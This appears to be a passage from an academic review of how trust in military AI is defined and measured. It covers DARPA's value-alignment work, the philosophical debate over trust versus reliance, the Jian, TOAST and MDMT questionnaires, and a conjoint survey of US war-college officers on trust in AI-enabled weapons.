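If warfighters need to understand a weapon's values, the weapon must have some. Roff and Danks themselves doubt that it does. They say that autonomous weapons lack human beliefs, desires and reasons, and that the concepts people use to explain one another need not apply, particularly to machines that learn. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) denies outright that moral considerations influence what technology does. Roff and Danks's argument might then show that soldiers can never have the trust they need, however much armed forces reform training.

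Machines can have "values" in a weaker sense. In the Increment interview, Danks says that to trust a system in a novel situation, people need to know what it prioritises and which actions it can take. A drone that always breaks off an attack when a child appears has a priority in this sense, whether or not anything matters to it.

Chhogyal and colleagues turn values of this kind into a formula. One agent's trust in another is a weighted sum of two parts: the other's record, which counts as zero if there is none, and what the first agent knows about it. The second part is the number of values the two agents share minus the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the other's. Suppose a commander cares about speed, secrecy, sparing civilians and saving fuel. A drone shares the first two values, but its programmers also programmed it to destroy as much as possible, which conflicts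 with sparing civilians, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. A second drone shares the same two values and conflicts only with saving fuel, so it also scores 1. A sensible commander would not trust them equally, so the formula at least needs to weight the individual values. It also assumes that programmers have explicitly written each agent's values into it, which they have not done for a neural network that learns from data.

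The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has taken a more empirical approach in its In the Moment programme, which concerns triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. The programme aims to measure how closely an algorithm's priorities match those of a human decision-maker and, according to DARPA (2022), to produce a score that predicts whether users will trust the algorithm. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the score as a way to establish appropriate trust. Turek described the planned test to I-Connect007 in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Triage professionals read decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one or a human, and then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

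In *ALIGN* (2025), a language model had to choose between treating a thief and treating the person who had tried to stop the thief. By default it chose the thief, whose injuries were more serious. When the researchers prompted it to give weight to moral desert, it chose the other patient on grounds of "moral merit". Alignment here can mean that the model has a priority that researchers can identify and even set. But a prompt was enough to reverse that priority, and few soldiers would trust a medic whose views on treating the enemy's wounded were that easy to change.

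Early results support the programme's main idea. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's aligned AI earned higher trust ratings than baseline models in the first phase, though Kitware is reporting on its own product. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* also reports that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes predicts willingness to delegate.

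Some aspects of values-based trust can therefore be measured, but what the programme measures differs from what Roff and Danks asked for. A medic may delegate to an algorithm because its decisions resemble her own, without understanding why it makes them. Similarity is also a poor guide to quality, since an algorithm that matches a bad medic will make bad decisions. DARPA tries to avoid this by using trusted humans as the model, but then someone has to decide which humans deserve trust. DARPA (2024) leaves open the question of which characteristics make a person trustworthy.

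### Trusting a machine and merely relying on it

Some philosophers would say that all these researchers are wrong to call their subject trust, and one critic describes trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". As Everett and colleagues summarise the objection, genuine trust is an attitude towards someone who can act out of goodwill or recognise a commitment. AI has no such motives, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it.

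Betrayal is usually the example used to distinguish trust from reliance. A patrol whose truck breaks down is stranded and probably furious, but a driver who sells the truck and walks home has betrayed the patrol, which a mechanical fault cannot do. On this view, a definition of trust as expected performance describes reliance, and changing the terminology would not fix that.

A version of this objection appears in military writing. Under mission command, a commander states the intended result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, which requires mutual trust. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) holds that this principle does not apply to machines because they cannot return trust, and that a commander instead develops "confidence" in them through shared experience.

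Everett and colleagues reply that whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust is a separate question from whether people treat it as if it could. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In one study, participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. The comparison is not very demanding, because people don't rely on the moon or a number to perform a function. "I trust my parachute" would be a better test, since a parachute has a function but no goodwill. If people find it as natural to speak of trusting a parachute as of trusting an AI, the study shows only that they use "trust" for things they rely on.

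Even so, the reply justifies studying the attitude. A soldier who feels betrayed by a drone may be confused about drones, but her feeling can still affect whether she launches the next one. The philosophers' objection has more force against claims about what soldiers should feel. If a drone cannot owe anyone anything, a training course that encourages soldiers to think of it as a loyal comrade teaches them something false.

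### Moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that the words people use to express trust fall into four groups. Two concern whether someone is reliable and capable, and together make up performance trust. The other two concern whether someone is ethical and sincere, and make up moral trust. Everett and colleagues stress that people can have moral trust in a machine that is not a moral agent, as long as they judge it by its potential for harm as well as its ability. They report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral, even though better sensors could make them more efficient than humans.

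Wood shows how expected performance and trustworthiness can differ. One system reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another strikes less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Asking which is more trustworthy means ranking reliability and restraint on a single scale. The answer also depends on the user. A regular unit fighting a similar army may trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would consider useless or worse.

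A defender of the narrow definition can reply that Wood has described the task too narrowly. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles come within range, 15 of them so close to civilians that attacking them would be unlawful. The first system strikes 95 vehicles, including 14 of those 15. The second strikes 80 and leaves all 15 alone. The first system scores higher if the tester counts strikes, but the second scores higher if the tester counts right decisions. The first makes 82 right decisions (81 lawful strikes and one vehicle rightly spared), and the second makes 95 (80 lawful strikes and 15 vehicles rightly spared). A tester who includes restraint in the task can measure much of what Wood calls ethical and report it as performance.

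This works only if the testers agree which strikes are unlawful. The principle of proportionality requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and competent lawyers can disagree about the result. A test score would then partly reflect the views of whoever decided which answers were correct.

Sincerity is harder to define in terms of performance. Wood thinks testing could show that an opaque system is capable, reliable and, though he finds the word awkward, ethical. But he finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere. Designers could program it to give signs of sincerity, but handlers who realized the signs were programmed might trust it less. Everett and colleagues think sincerity matters more now that language models have a reputation for "lying", or producing false statements. A staff officer might also worry that the reasons listed in an AI-written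 plan are not what produced it. Balis and O'Neill call an explanation "a story about a decision" and warn that even a compelling one may not be true.

Psychologists have built questionnaire scales for moral trust. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) measured both reliability trust and interpersonal trust among the American public. Researchers can therefore no longer justify leaving out moral trust by saying it is impossible to ask about.

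### Five kinds of trust multiplied together

Balis and O'Neill leave motives out of their definition of trust, but they give a richer account of where trust comes from. They describe five "trust points", each of which can fail separately.

Deployment trust concerns the purpose for which an armed force uses AI. Society, the organisation and individual soldiers must accept that purpose, and suppliers and allies may have to as well. Google, for example, withdrew from a military contract in 2018 after its employees objected. Data trust concerns the inputs, which an enemy may try to falsify. Output trust concerns the results. It is easier to build for the location of one's own units, which staff can check, than for an enemy's intentions. Organisational trust concerns the surrounding system of headquarters, staff and command, which Balis and O'Neill think armed forces must redesign to benefit from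 AI.

Process trust, which concerns how the system turns data into results, often depends on people. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. A philosopher might say that the paratroopers now trusted the supervisor and relied on the machine. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, and they expect it to fade as AI spreads to users who have never met the people behind the system.

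Balis and O'Neill describe the five points as multiplicative, so if one is zero, the whole is zero. If each point scored 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average would be 0.9, but the product would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Multiplying the scores also leaves little room to make up for a weak point by strengthening the others. If process trust fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the other four would each have to rise from 0.9 to more than 0.99 to keep the product at 0.59. This matters because they advise armed forces to strengthen the other points as AI becomes harder to understand.

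The idea behind the rule is sensible, because perfect software is no use to a commander who knows that the enemy has corrupted all its data. But multiplying requires five measurements on comparable scales, and it is hard to say what would make organisational trust 0.9 rather than 0.7. It is also unclear whose trust the result describes. A public opinion poll might measure part of deployment trust, while data specialists are best placed to judge the inputs and commanders the outputs, so multiplying their answers gives a number that matches nobody's attitude. The five points work better as a checklist for finding out why a unit refuses to use its software, and a researcher could ask about each one separately.

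### What talk of trust leaves out

In *Trusting technology to wage war*, Troath examines American, British and Australian defence documents and argues that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt military AI. In her view, it directs attention to whether the technology is trustworthy and away from whom they will use it against and for what purposes. She builds on Maja Zehfuss's argument that talk of ethics has legitimised war and even made it more violent.

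Troath cites the Royal Australian Navy's statement that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if trust were certain to follow. An Australian Army diagram ends with "Trusted Autonomy" replacing existing equipment. An American naval advisory committee says that adversaries are almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust in autonomous systems. She finds that armed forces in all three countries present themselves as the side that cares about trust and ethics.

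Troath's evidence shows how armed forces write, and she says she has not traced effects on practice or policy decisions. Because she concentrated on documents that use the language of trust, her evidence also cannot show how common that language is in defence writing as a whole. The political questions do not disappear everywhere. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that in international talks on regulating autonomous weapons, governments speak of human control and hardly ever of trust. That debate covers some of what Troath finds missing, such as where a weapon may operate and for how long, but gives little attention to whether a particular war is just.

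Her argument is still a useful warning about how people read survey results. If 80 per cent of officers say they trust a targeting system, a minister may quote the figure as if the officers had approved of the targets. Under a definition based on expected performance, they have said only that they expect the system to work. A narrow definition can limit this misuse if researchers state it wherever they publish the figure.

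McFarland describes a model of trust that could make such statements more exact. A user trusts an AI system to fulfil a "contract", which specifies what the system must do and in what circumstances. For example, it might have to classify a target as military or civilian and clearly explain how it reached that assessment. Trust is warranted if the system can fulfil the contract. The contract may include conditions under which the system must not fire, so testers could check part of what moral trust covers. Politicians and commanders would still have to answer Troath's questions about who the targets are and why.

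## Questionnaires and what their items capture

Researchers usually measure officers' trust in a targeting system with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use this method. The questions determine what a study measures, whatever definition of trust its introduction gives. An officer who rates a system as "reliable" expresses performance trust, while one who rates it as having "integrity" expresses moral trust. Some questionnaires add the two ratings together.

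### How researchers build a scale

A scale is a set of questions, or items, whose answers researchers combine into a score. Several items usually work better than one because people interpret any single question differently, and some of these differences cancel out in the combined score. The Attitudes toward AI in Defense scale is a good example because *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* (Hadlington, Binder and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how it was built.

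The questionnaire began as a pool of 29 statements based on earlier surveys, defence strategies and popular stories about AI. Each statement completed the sentence "The use of AI in Defense could", for example with "save lives" or "be used to spy on us". Two reviewers who knew the field commented on the drafts. In April 2022, 1,590 members of an online panel rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

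Hadlington and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. If people who agree that AI could save lives also tend to agree that it could protect critical infrastructure, one underlying attitude (a factor) may explain both answers. The researchers looked for factors in half of their sample and dropped items that were only weakly related to any factor, items that were closely related to two, and items that had little in common with the rest. Fifteen items remained, nine about positive outcomes and six about negative ones. They then checked that the same two groups fitted the other half of the sample, in case the pattern had arisen by chance.

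Researchers also test a scale's reliability, meaning whether people answer the items in a group consistently. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and Scharowski and colleagues count anything above 0.8 as good. The positive items reached 0.90 and the negative ones 0.86. A high alpha suggests that the items measure the same thing, but doesn't show what that thing is. For example, twelve questions about whether software is fast would probably have a high alpha but measure trust very poorly.

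To find out what a scale measures, researchers have to validate it, for example by comparing it with a scale for something related, checking that scores fall when a system gets worse, or testing whether scores predict what people do. Hadlington and colleagues compared their scale with an existing one that measures attitudes to AI in general. Positive general attitudes went with expecting benefits in defence (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Oddly, negative general attitudes went with expecting benefits (0.40) almost as strongly as with expecting harm (0.45). The paper reports no comparison with behaviour, which would be hard to arrange for members of the public who will never use a military system.

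Factor analysis keeps items whose answers correlate, which may not be the items that matter most. The removed items included statements that AI in defence could "be morally wrong", "raise serious ethical issues" and "dehumanize human conflict". The statement that it could "be used unethically by those in power" stayed. The final scale therefore covers misuse but barely captures the view that machines should not kill even when the people in charge are decent.

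This scale measures what people expect from military AI in general, and respondents don't have to depend on a system, so it implements none of the competing definitions of trust. The word "could" makes the items easy to agree with, because a person can agree that AI could make errors leading to collateral damage whether they think the chance is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. That may be partly why expected benefits and expected harms were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), and why people on average mildly agreed with both.

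### The Jian checklist

The most popular published trust questionnaire is the checklist for trust between people and automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed in 2000. It goes by at least three names in the literature, which is a minor case of the jangle fallacy. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) count over 1,400 citations of the checklist.

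Jian and her co-authors collected words that describe trust and distrust, then asked participants how closely each word related to trust or distrust. The more closely participants related a word to trust, the less closely they related it to distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale.

The checklist has 12 statements, which users rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Seven express trust, including "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and combine all 12. Wright and colleagues note that the original work did not test whether the scores agree with related measures or differ from unrelated ones.

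This checklist mixes performance trust and moral trust, as Everett and colleagues point out. If the total score rises by half a point after a contractor improves a system's accuracy, the researcher cannot tell from it whether officers only find the software more reliable or also think better of its integrity. Lushenko leaves integrity out of his definition, so he could use individual items but not the total.

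### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian's evidence was about words, so it did not show whether someone can both trust and distrust the same machine. People can feel both love and hate for the same person, even though the words are opposites.

Wright and colleagues tested this on data from six of the laboratory's experiments. Participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment while supervising a vehicle that drove through it. They filled in the checklist repeatedly. The researchers removed incomplete, contradictory and suspiciously fast answers, which left 503 questionnaires from 91 people. Some people contributed many more questionnaires than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the first usable one from each person.

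Both analyses produced two factors, with the five distrust items in one and the seven trust items in the other. When the distrust items were reverse-scored, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 with one questionnaire per person, so people who trusted the agent more usually distrusted it less, though there were many exceptions. The last item, about familiarity with the system, fitted poorly. Several of the trust items were so similar that the researchers suggest shortening the checklist.

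Wright and colleagues write that the two-factor model fits well, but the test they cite is significant in both datasets, which normally counts against a model. With a large sample, this test rejects almost any model, but 91 people is not a large sample. The answers do seem to fall into two groups, though two factors don't fully explain them.

The larger study by Scharowski and colleagues also supports measuring trust and distrust separately. They showed 1,485 American residents two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other, where the car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly. Treating trust and distrust as two factors fitted better, though one measure of fit still missed its target, and the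 factors correlated at −0.70. They advise researchers to report two scores and never a total.

The wording of the items could also explain both findings. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or skip over, and this alone can create a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues concede this but think there are independent reasons to separate trust from distrust. Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding negative statements about performance, such as "The system is inaccurate", and checking whether they group with the other negative items or with "reliable".

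If the two are distinct, the total score can hide a lot. Suppose three analysts each get a total of exactly 4 out of 7:

- One gives every item a 4.
- One has barely used the software. She gives 2 to all seven trust items, 1 to four of the distrust items and 2 to the fifth.
- One knows that the software is excellent by day and useless at night. She gives 6 to all seven trust items, 7 to four of the distrust items and 6 to the fifth.

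A commander who sees only the totals would send all three analysts on the same training course, though the second needs experience with the software and the third may need no training. Scharowski and colleagues think high trust combined with high distrust can be the best state, since a user can trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others.

Scoring trust and distrust separately has so far been less revealing in practice. Wright and colleagues reanalyzed one of the six experiments, in which 20 people classified possible threats with help from an agent that explained its reasoning to different degrees. With the single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to complete the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent completed it. With separate scores, the drop in trust just missed significance and distrust did not change reliably.

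The agent's perceived reliability was correlated with participants' trust scores in all four conditions, but with their distrust scores in only one. The distrust items may therefore measure something other than low expected performance, perhaps a suspicion of being deceived. But a sample of 20 can easily miss a moderate correlation, so the evidence for this is weak.

### A questionnaire for defence testers

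Wojton, Porter and Lane, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. The Jian checklist was already 20 years old by then, so Porter and Fealing (2022) overstate the gap when they write, in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, that until recently researchers could judge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. A better reason for a new scale is that older ones tend to treat simple software as if it had intentions, which operators disliked and which made the data worse. A pilot asked whether her ground-collision avoidance system is "deceptive", for example, may reasonably stop taking the questionnaire seriously.

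TOAST has nine items. Four are about understanding, such as whether users know what the system should do and where its limits are. Five are about performance, such as whether the system performs consistently and helps users reach their goals. TOAST's developers tested it on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one, and found the same two factors in both. Scores also predicted answers to questions about related attitudes.

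TOAST comes closest of the four instruments to Lushenko's definition. Its performance items measure performance trust, and its understanding items add something like Lee and See's "process", the user's grasp of how the automation works. It has no items on moral trust. Commanders who worry about whether a system spares civilians could express that only through the performance items, and only if they count restraint as part of the task.

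The understanding items could also distinguish between the two imaginary systems that are each right 80 times in 100. An analyst who knows that System A fails only at night could rate its performance the same as System B's but say that she understands A's limits much better. However, TOAST measures how well users think they understand a system. An officer who has just had a polished briefing may give his understanding the highest rating but be unable to name any condition in which the software fails. Testers could detect this by adding a short quiz on when the system fails.

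### Performance and moral trust as separate scores

Malle and Ullman based the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) on their distinction between performance trust and moral trust. They designed it for robots, but it also suits other machines and people. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they describe starting with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asking people whether each was more like trusting an agent to complete a task or trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected the words and phrases to form two groups but found four, which they named reliable, capable, ethical and sincere.

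The first version has four items for each group. People rate a robot from 0 to 7 on words such as "predictable", "skilled", "principled" and "candid". The scoring instructions, *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), call the average of the reliable and capable items "capacity trust", which later publications call performance trust. For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups of their own choosing, and a fifth dimension, benevolence, appeared. The 20 items in that version, listed in full in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), include "kind" and "has goodwill", which may be hard to apply to military AI.

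To avoid meaningless ratings, Malle and Ullman put a "Does Not Fit" option next to every item and count it as a missing answer. People choose it more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. The average then describes only the people who gave a rating. If 70 of 100 officers say that "sincere" does not fit a targeting system, the average comes from the 30 who think software can be sincere. Researchers should report the number who chose "Does Not Fit" along with the average.

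The MDMT is the only one of the four instruments that scores performance trust and moral trust separately, so supporters of either a narrow or a broad definition can use it. But it does not separate performance from predictability, because "predictable" is one of the four reliability items. If an analyst rates System A five points higher than System B on "predictable" and the same on everything else, System A's reliability score is only 1.25 points higher.

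Malle and Ullman's study of words about trust suggested four or five dimensions, but when people rate an actual robot or person, the MDMT's subscales often correlate above 0.5, and factor analysis typically finds only two groups. The word study by Jian's team suggested one dimension, but ratings of machines later showed two. How people sort words about trust seems to be a poor guide to how many separate judgements they make about a machine.

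Some evidence suggests that moral and performance scores can change independently. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small robot violated participants' trust by design. Their moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). However, technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, and 0.07 is close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so performance trust may well have changed too. Malle and Ullman also report that in Ullman's dissertation each subscale responded to matching information. For example, learning that an agent was kind changed benevolence ratings more than ratings on the other subscales.

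Validation remains the weak point. *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, found no validity test in the main paper on the scale's first version. It found none in the paper on the second version either, though it notes that much of the detail is in the dissertation. Ullman and Malle did run a larger experiment, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, with 798 participants in 32 conditions. But *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that participants in this kind of validation read a sentence about a robot and then some new information. A scale validated this way may not work for soldiers who have spent a week with the machine.

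| Instrument | Items | Subscales | Tested on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 | None originally; trust and distrust in later analyses | 91 people in Army simulations; 1,485 Americans who watched videos | Performance and moral trust, mixed |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding; performance | A military-affiliated and a civilian sample | Performance trust and felt understanding |
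| MDMT | 16, later 20 | Reliable, capable, ethical, sincere; later also benevolent | 798 people (first version) | Performance and moral trust, separately |
| Attitudes toward AI in Defense | 15 | Positive outcomes; negative outcomes | 1,590 members of the public | Expected consequences of military AI |

### How far the scales agree

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust measures, which do not all measure the same thing. Everett and colleagues compare 12 scales, which range from 3 to 40 items. Six of the 12 include items on both performance and morality. Some scales also cover familiarity with similar systems, faith in the system's advice, or whether the user likes the system.

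Many researchers do not use a published scale. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 ways to measure trust in automation, 16 of them based on self-report. The most common was a custom scale that researchers wrote for their own study, often with a single question such as how much the user trusts the system. Lushenko's survey of officers also relies on a single rating. The review largely accepts this practice, since one well-chosen question can sometimes predict outcomes as well as a long scale and interrupts the task less, but it favors taking that question from a validated scale.

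Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of validated questionnaires, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers check whether the altered version still works. The new wording may affect responses, because people judge technology differently depending on what it is called. A 2025 review, *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, warns that altering a validated survey's components can easily undermine it.

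Some newer work ties the questions to a particular task. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, presents an Arizona State University pilot of an instrument for engineers who test AI systems. One scenario involves an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT team. Questions about the specific machine and task made the answers easier to interpret, and scores were higher for an AI system designed to be more responsive. However, some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses. A task-specific scale also makes it harder to compare trust in an email filter with trust in a missile-warning system, though such a comparison may not be useful.

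### What ratings can and cannot show

Ratings alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. Adding a test of the system's accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because trust and accuracy are measured in different units. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that answered every question correctly received an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7. Nobody can say whether that was too low, because the questions were easy, the video was short, and no one has established what score a perfect chatbot should receive.

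The experiment shows that the checklist responds to large differences, since the chatbot that got basic facts wrong scored only 2.00. We can't tell from this whether it would respond to a smaller one, such as a drop in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. Kohn and colleagues report evidence that the checklist is less sensitive than some other measures and biased towards positive answers.

Some questionnaires avoid the problem of units by asking for percentages. One scale for robots asks what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully". A tester can compare each person's answer directly with the robot's record, but a group's average can hide individual errors. If half of a platoon expects 95 per cent and the other half 65, the average is 80. If the robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the platoon looks perfectly calibrated, although every soldier is wrong by 15 points.

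Expectations can also differ from behaviour. Kohn and colleagues note that self-reports and behaviour are correlated, though not closely, and that both respond to changes in reliability. Ratings taken after a task depend on memory, while ratings taken during it interrupt the work and may worsen performance. Razin and Alexander add that surveys capture only what users are consciously aware of. Most of the validation behind the four instruments compares ratings with other ratings, or with what participants had just seen or read, so it provides little evidence on whether a high score predicts that a crew will follow the system's advice under fire.

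Unlike behavioural measures, questionnaires work for people who have not used the system, such as officers whose unit has yet to buy it and members of the public who will never use it. A scale with several subscales can also help explain why someone refuses to use a system. A successful exercise might change the mind of an officer who rates the system low on "reliable", but probably not of one who rates it low on "ethical".

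Ratings are especially useful when people have no choice about using a system, like the fires officer whose commander orders him to use his software. His ratings are informative only if he believes his commander will not read them. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures, to see both whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act as if they do.

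## Survey experiments with military officers

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary the description of a targeting system and see how officers' trust ratings change. An ordinary questionnaire can measure how much officers trust the system, but if it asks what would change their minds, the answers may be wrong because people often misjudge their own reasons. Lushenko, who defines trust by expected performance, ran a survey experiment with senior American officers. The officers seem to have rated something broader than his definition covers.

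### How a conjoint experiment works

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge a series of profiles. Each profile describes an imaginary system using the same attributes, and a computer picks each attribute's value at random.

Suppose each profile gives only a weapon's accuracy and whether it has a regulator. Outside the experiment, accurate weapons may be more likely to have a regulator, so an officer who trusts them could be responding to either attribute. In the experiment, about half of the accurate weapons and about half of the inaccurate ones have a regulator. The two groups are otherwise alike, so if officers rate the accurate weapons higher on average, accuracy must be the reason. Researchers call the difference between the two average ratings the average marginal component effect. The method works the same way with nine attributes, and no officer has to see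 every combination.

Many conjoint experiments ask people to choose between profiles. Ralston and Spindel, for example, asked respondents to select between two candidates for promotion in the armed forces. An effect in such a study is a change in the probability that people pick a profile. Lushenko showed officers one profile at a time and asked for a rating, so his effects are changes in the average rating. He describes them as changes in the "probability" of trust, which could mislead readers. An effect of −0.31 means that the average rating was 0.31 lower, not that the share of officers who trust the system fell by 31 percentage points.

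### The experiment at the war colleges

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College and the Naval War College, whose students include future generals and admirals. In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reports nearly 100 high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings. He calls the officers a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and says they do not represent the US military or even the Army and Navy.

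The officers imagined "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer then rated nine profiles, which varied in nine ways:

- platform (ground, air or space)
- purpose, such as strikes, protection or intelligence collection
- precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- autonomy (manual, shared between human and machine, or full)
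- number of civilians killed
- number of soldiers saved
- contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that had adopted the technology (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia)

Ratings ran from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko rescaled them from 0 to 1, so a 3 became 0.5 and each one-point step became 0.25. The table gives the main effects in both units. Where it shows a range, the two figures come from models with and without controls for officers' own views and characteristics.

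| Change in the profile | Effect on the 0–1 scale | Effect in points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Precision: maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Regulation: international instead of none | +0.09 to +0.10 | +0.36 to +0.40 |
| Autonomy: full instead of shared | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Purpose: intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
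| Mission contribution: high instead of medium | +0.04 to +0.05 | +0.16 to +0.20 |
| Platform | No meaningful effect | No meaningful effect |
| Other adopters | No meaningful effect | No meaningful effect |

Lushenko had predicted that officers would put more trust in ground-based systems and in technology that America's adversaries also used. Neither prediction held up.

He writes that servicemembers remain sceptical of AI, but the ratings look mildly positive. Most of his averages for individual features lie between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the midpoint. The exception is the 0.47 average for profiles with the most civilian deaths.

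The size of an effect depends on the range the researcher chose, so the results don't show that officers care almost three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. Deaths ranged from almost none to somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 (judging by one officer's comment), while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. If the worst system had hit the wrong target half the time, precision might have had a larger effect.

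Lushenko also emphasizes international regulation more than his data support. Profiles with international regulation averaged 0.67 and those with American regulation 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. Officers evidently wanted some regulation, but the experiment provides little evidence that they preferred international to American regulation.

The smaller effects need some caution too. Lushenko accepts results at the 10 per cent level, and nine attributes yield more than 20 comparisons, so about two would appear significant by chance even if officers had answered at random. The effects of civilian deaths, precision and full autonomy are much too clear to be due to chance. Results for combinations of attributes are less reliable. For example, trust fell by 0.12 for fully autonomous systems that carry out strikes, but at most about 70 ratings can have concerned such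 systems.

### What the officers were rating

The officers only gave ratings, so at best these capture the belief part of Lushenko's definition, not the decision to use a technology. They may not capture even that, because the question did not ask officers what performance they expected. Two officers could read the same profile, both expect the system to hit the right target 90 times in 100, and still give different ratings because their standards differ. One might consider 90 excellent and answer 5, while the other wants 95 and answers 2. One of Lushenko's respondents set such a standard, asking for precision "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems without a human to hold accountable.

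The profiles also left officers with little to be uncertain about, because they gave the technology's "outcomes", including how many civilians it killed and how much it helped the mission. Most definitions treat trust as an attitude towards something whose results are still in doubt. An officer who already knows that a system killed more than 1,000 civilians may give it a low rating simply because she disapproves of it. One respondent's objection to "fielding" a system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians while saving two soldiers at most sounds like an opinion about what the Army should buy. Some officers may instead have treated the outcomes as a track record and rated what they expected next time, but the ratings cannot show how many did.

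Another respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." If trust meant expecting good performance, this statement would be close to a contradiction. The officer apparently uses "trust" to mean something that good performance cannot earn, and his ratings went into the same averages as everyone else's.

Because the technology is imaginary, it has no actual accuracy against which to judge whether a trust rating of 4 is too high. The experiment therefore cannot measure calibration or detect overtrust. It does show that trust rose with stated precision, as it should. To test calibration, a researcher could describe a real system with known test results and ask officers how often they expect it to succeed.

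The officers seem to have answered carefully. Lushenko included an attention check and showed the same profile before and after the nine others, and officers' two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. He also took completion times into account, though his lower limit of one minute is lenient because it allows officers to spend less than seven seconds on each profile. The consistency makes it unlikely that the ratings are mostly noise, but it does not show whether officers were rating their expectations of a weapon or their approval of it.

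### Do civilian deaths and regulation count as performance?

Lushenko's definition of trust leaves out legitimacy and rightful conduct, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust in his experiment, and regulation had about as much effect as precision. The experiment varied deaths independently of precision. When two systems were equally precise, officers had more trust in the one that killed fewer civilians, which looks like a moral judgement.

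The best reply is again that sparing civilians is part of the task. Lushenko groups civilian deaths, soldiers saved and mission success under "perceived effectiveness". He notes that armed forces train their people to protect civilians, and that civilians' attitudes affect whether an operation can last.

Regulation can be seen as a form of assurance. A regulated system has presumably passed an inspection, so an officer might expect fewer of the failures that a precision rating does not cover. In RUSI's distinction between what trust is and what secures it, regulation might help secure trust by raising the expectation of good performance, without being part of that expectation.

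This reply is fairly convincing for civilian deaths, but it broadens what counts as performance. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". He was weighing some people's lives against others', and if that counts as assessing performance, performance includes moral judgements that the definition was meant to exclude.

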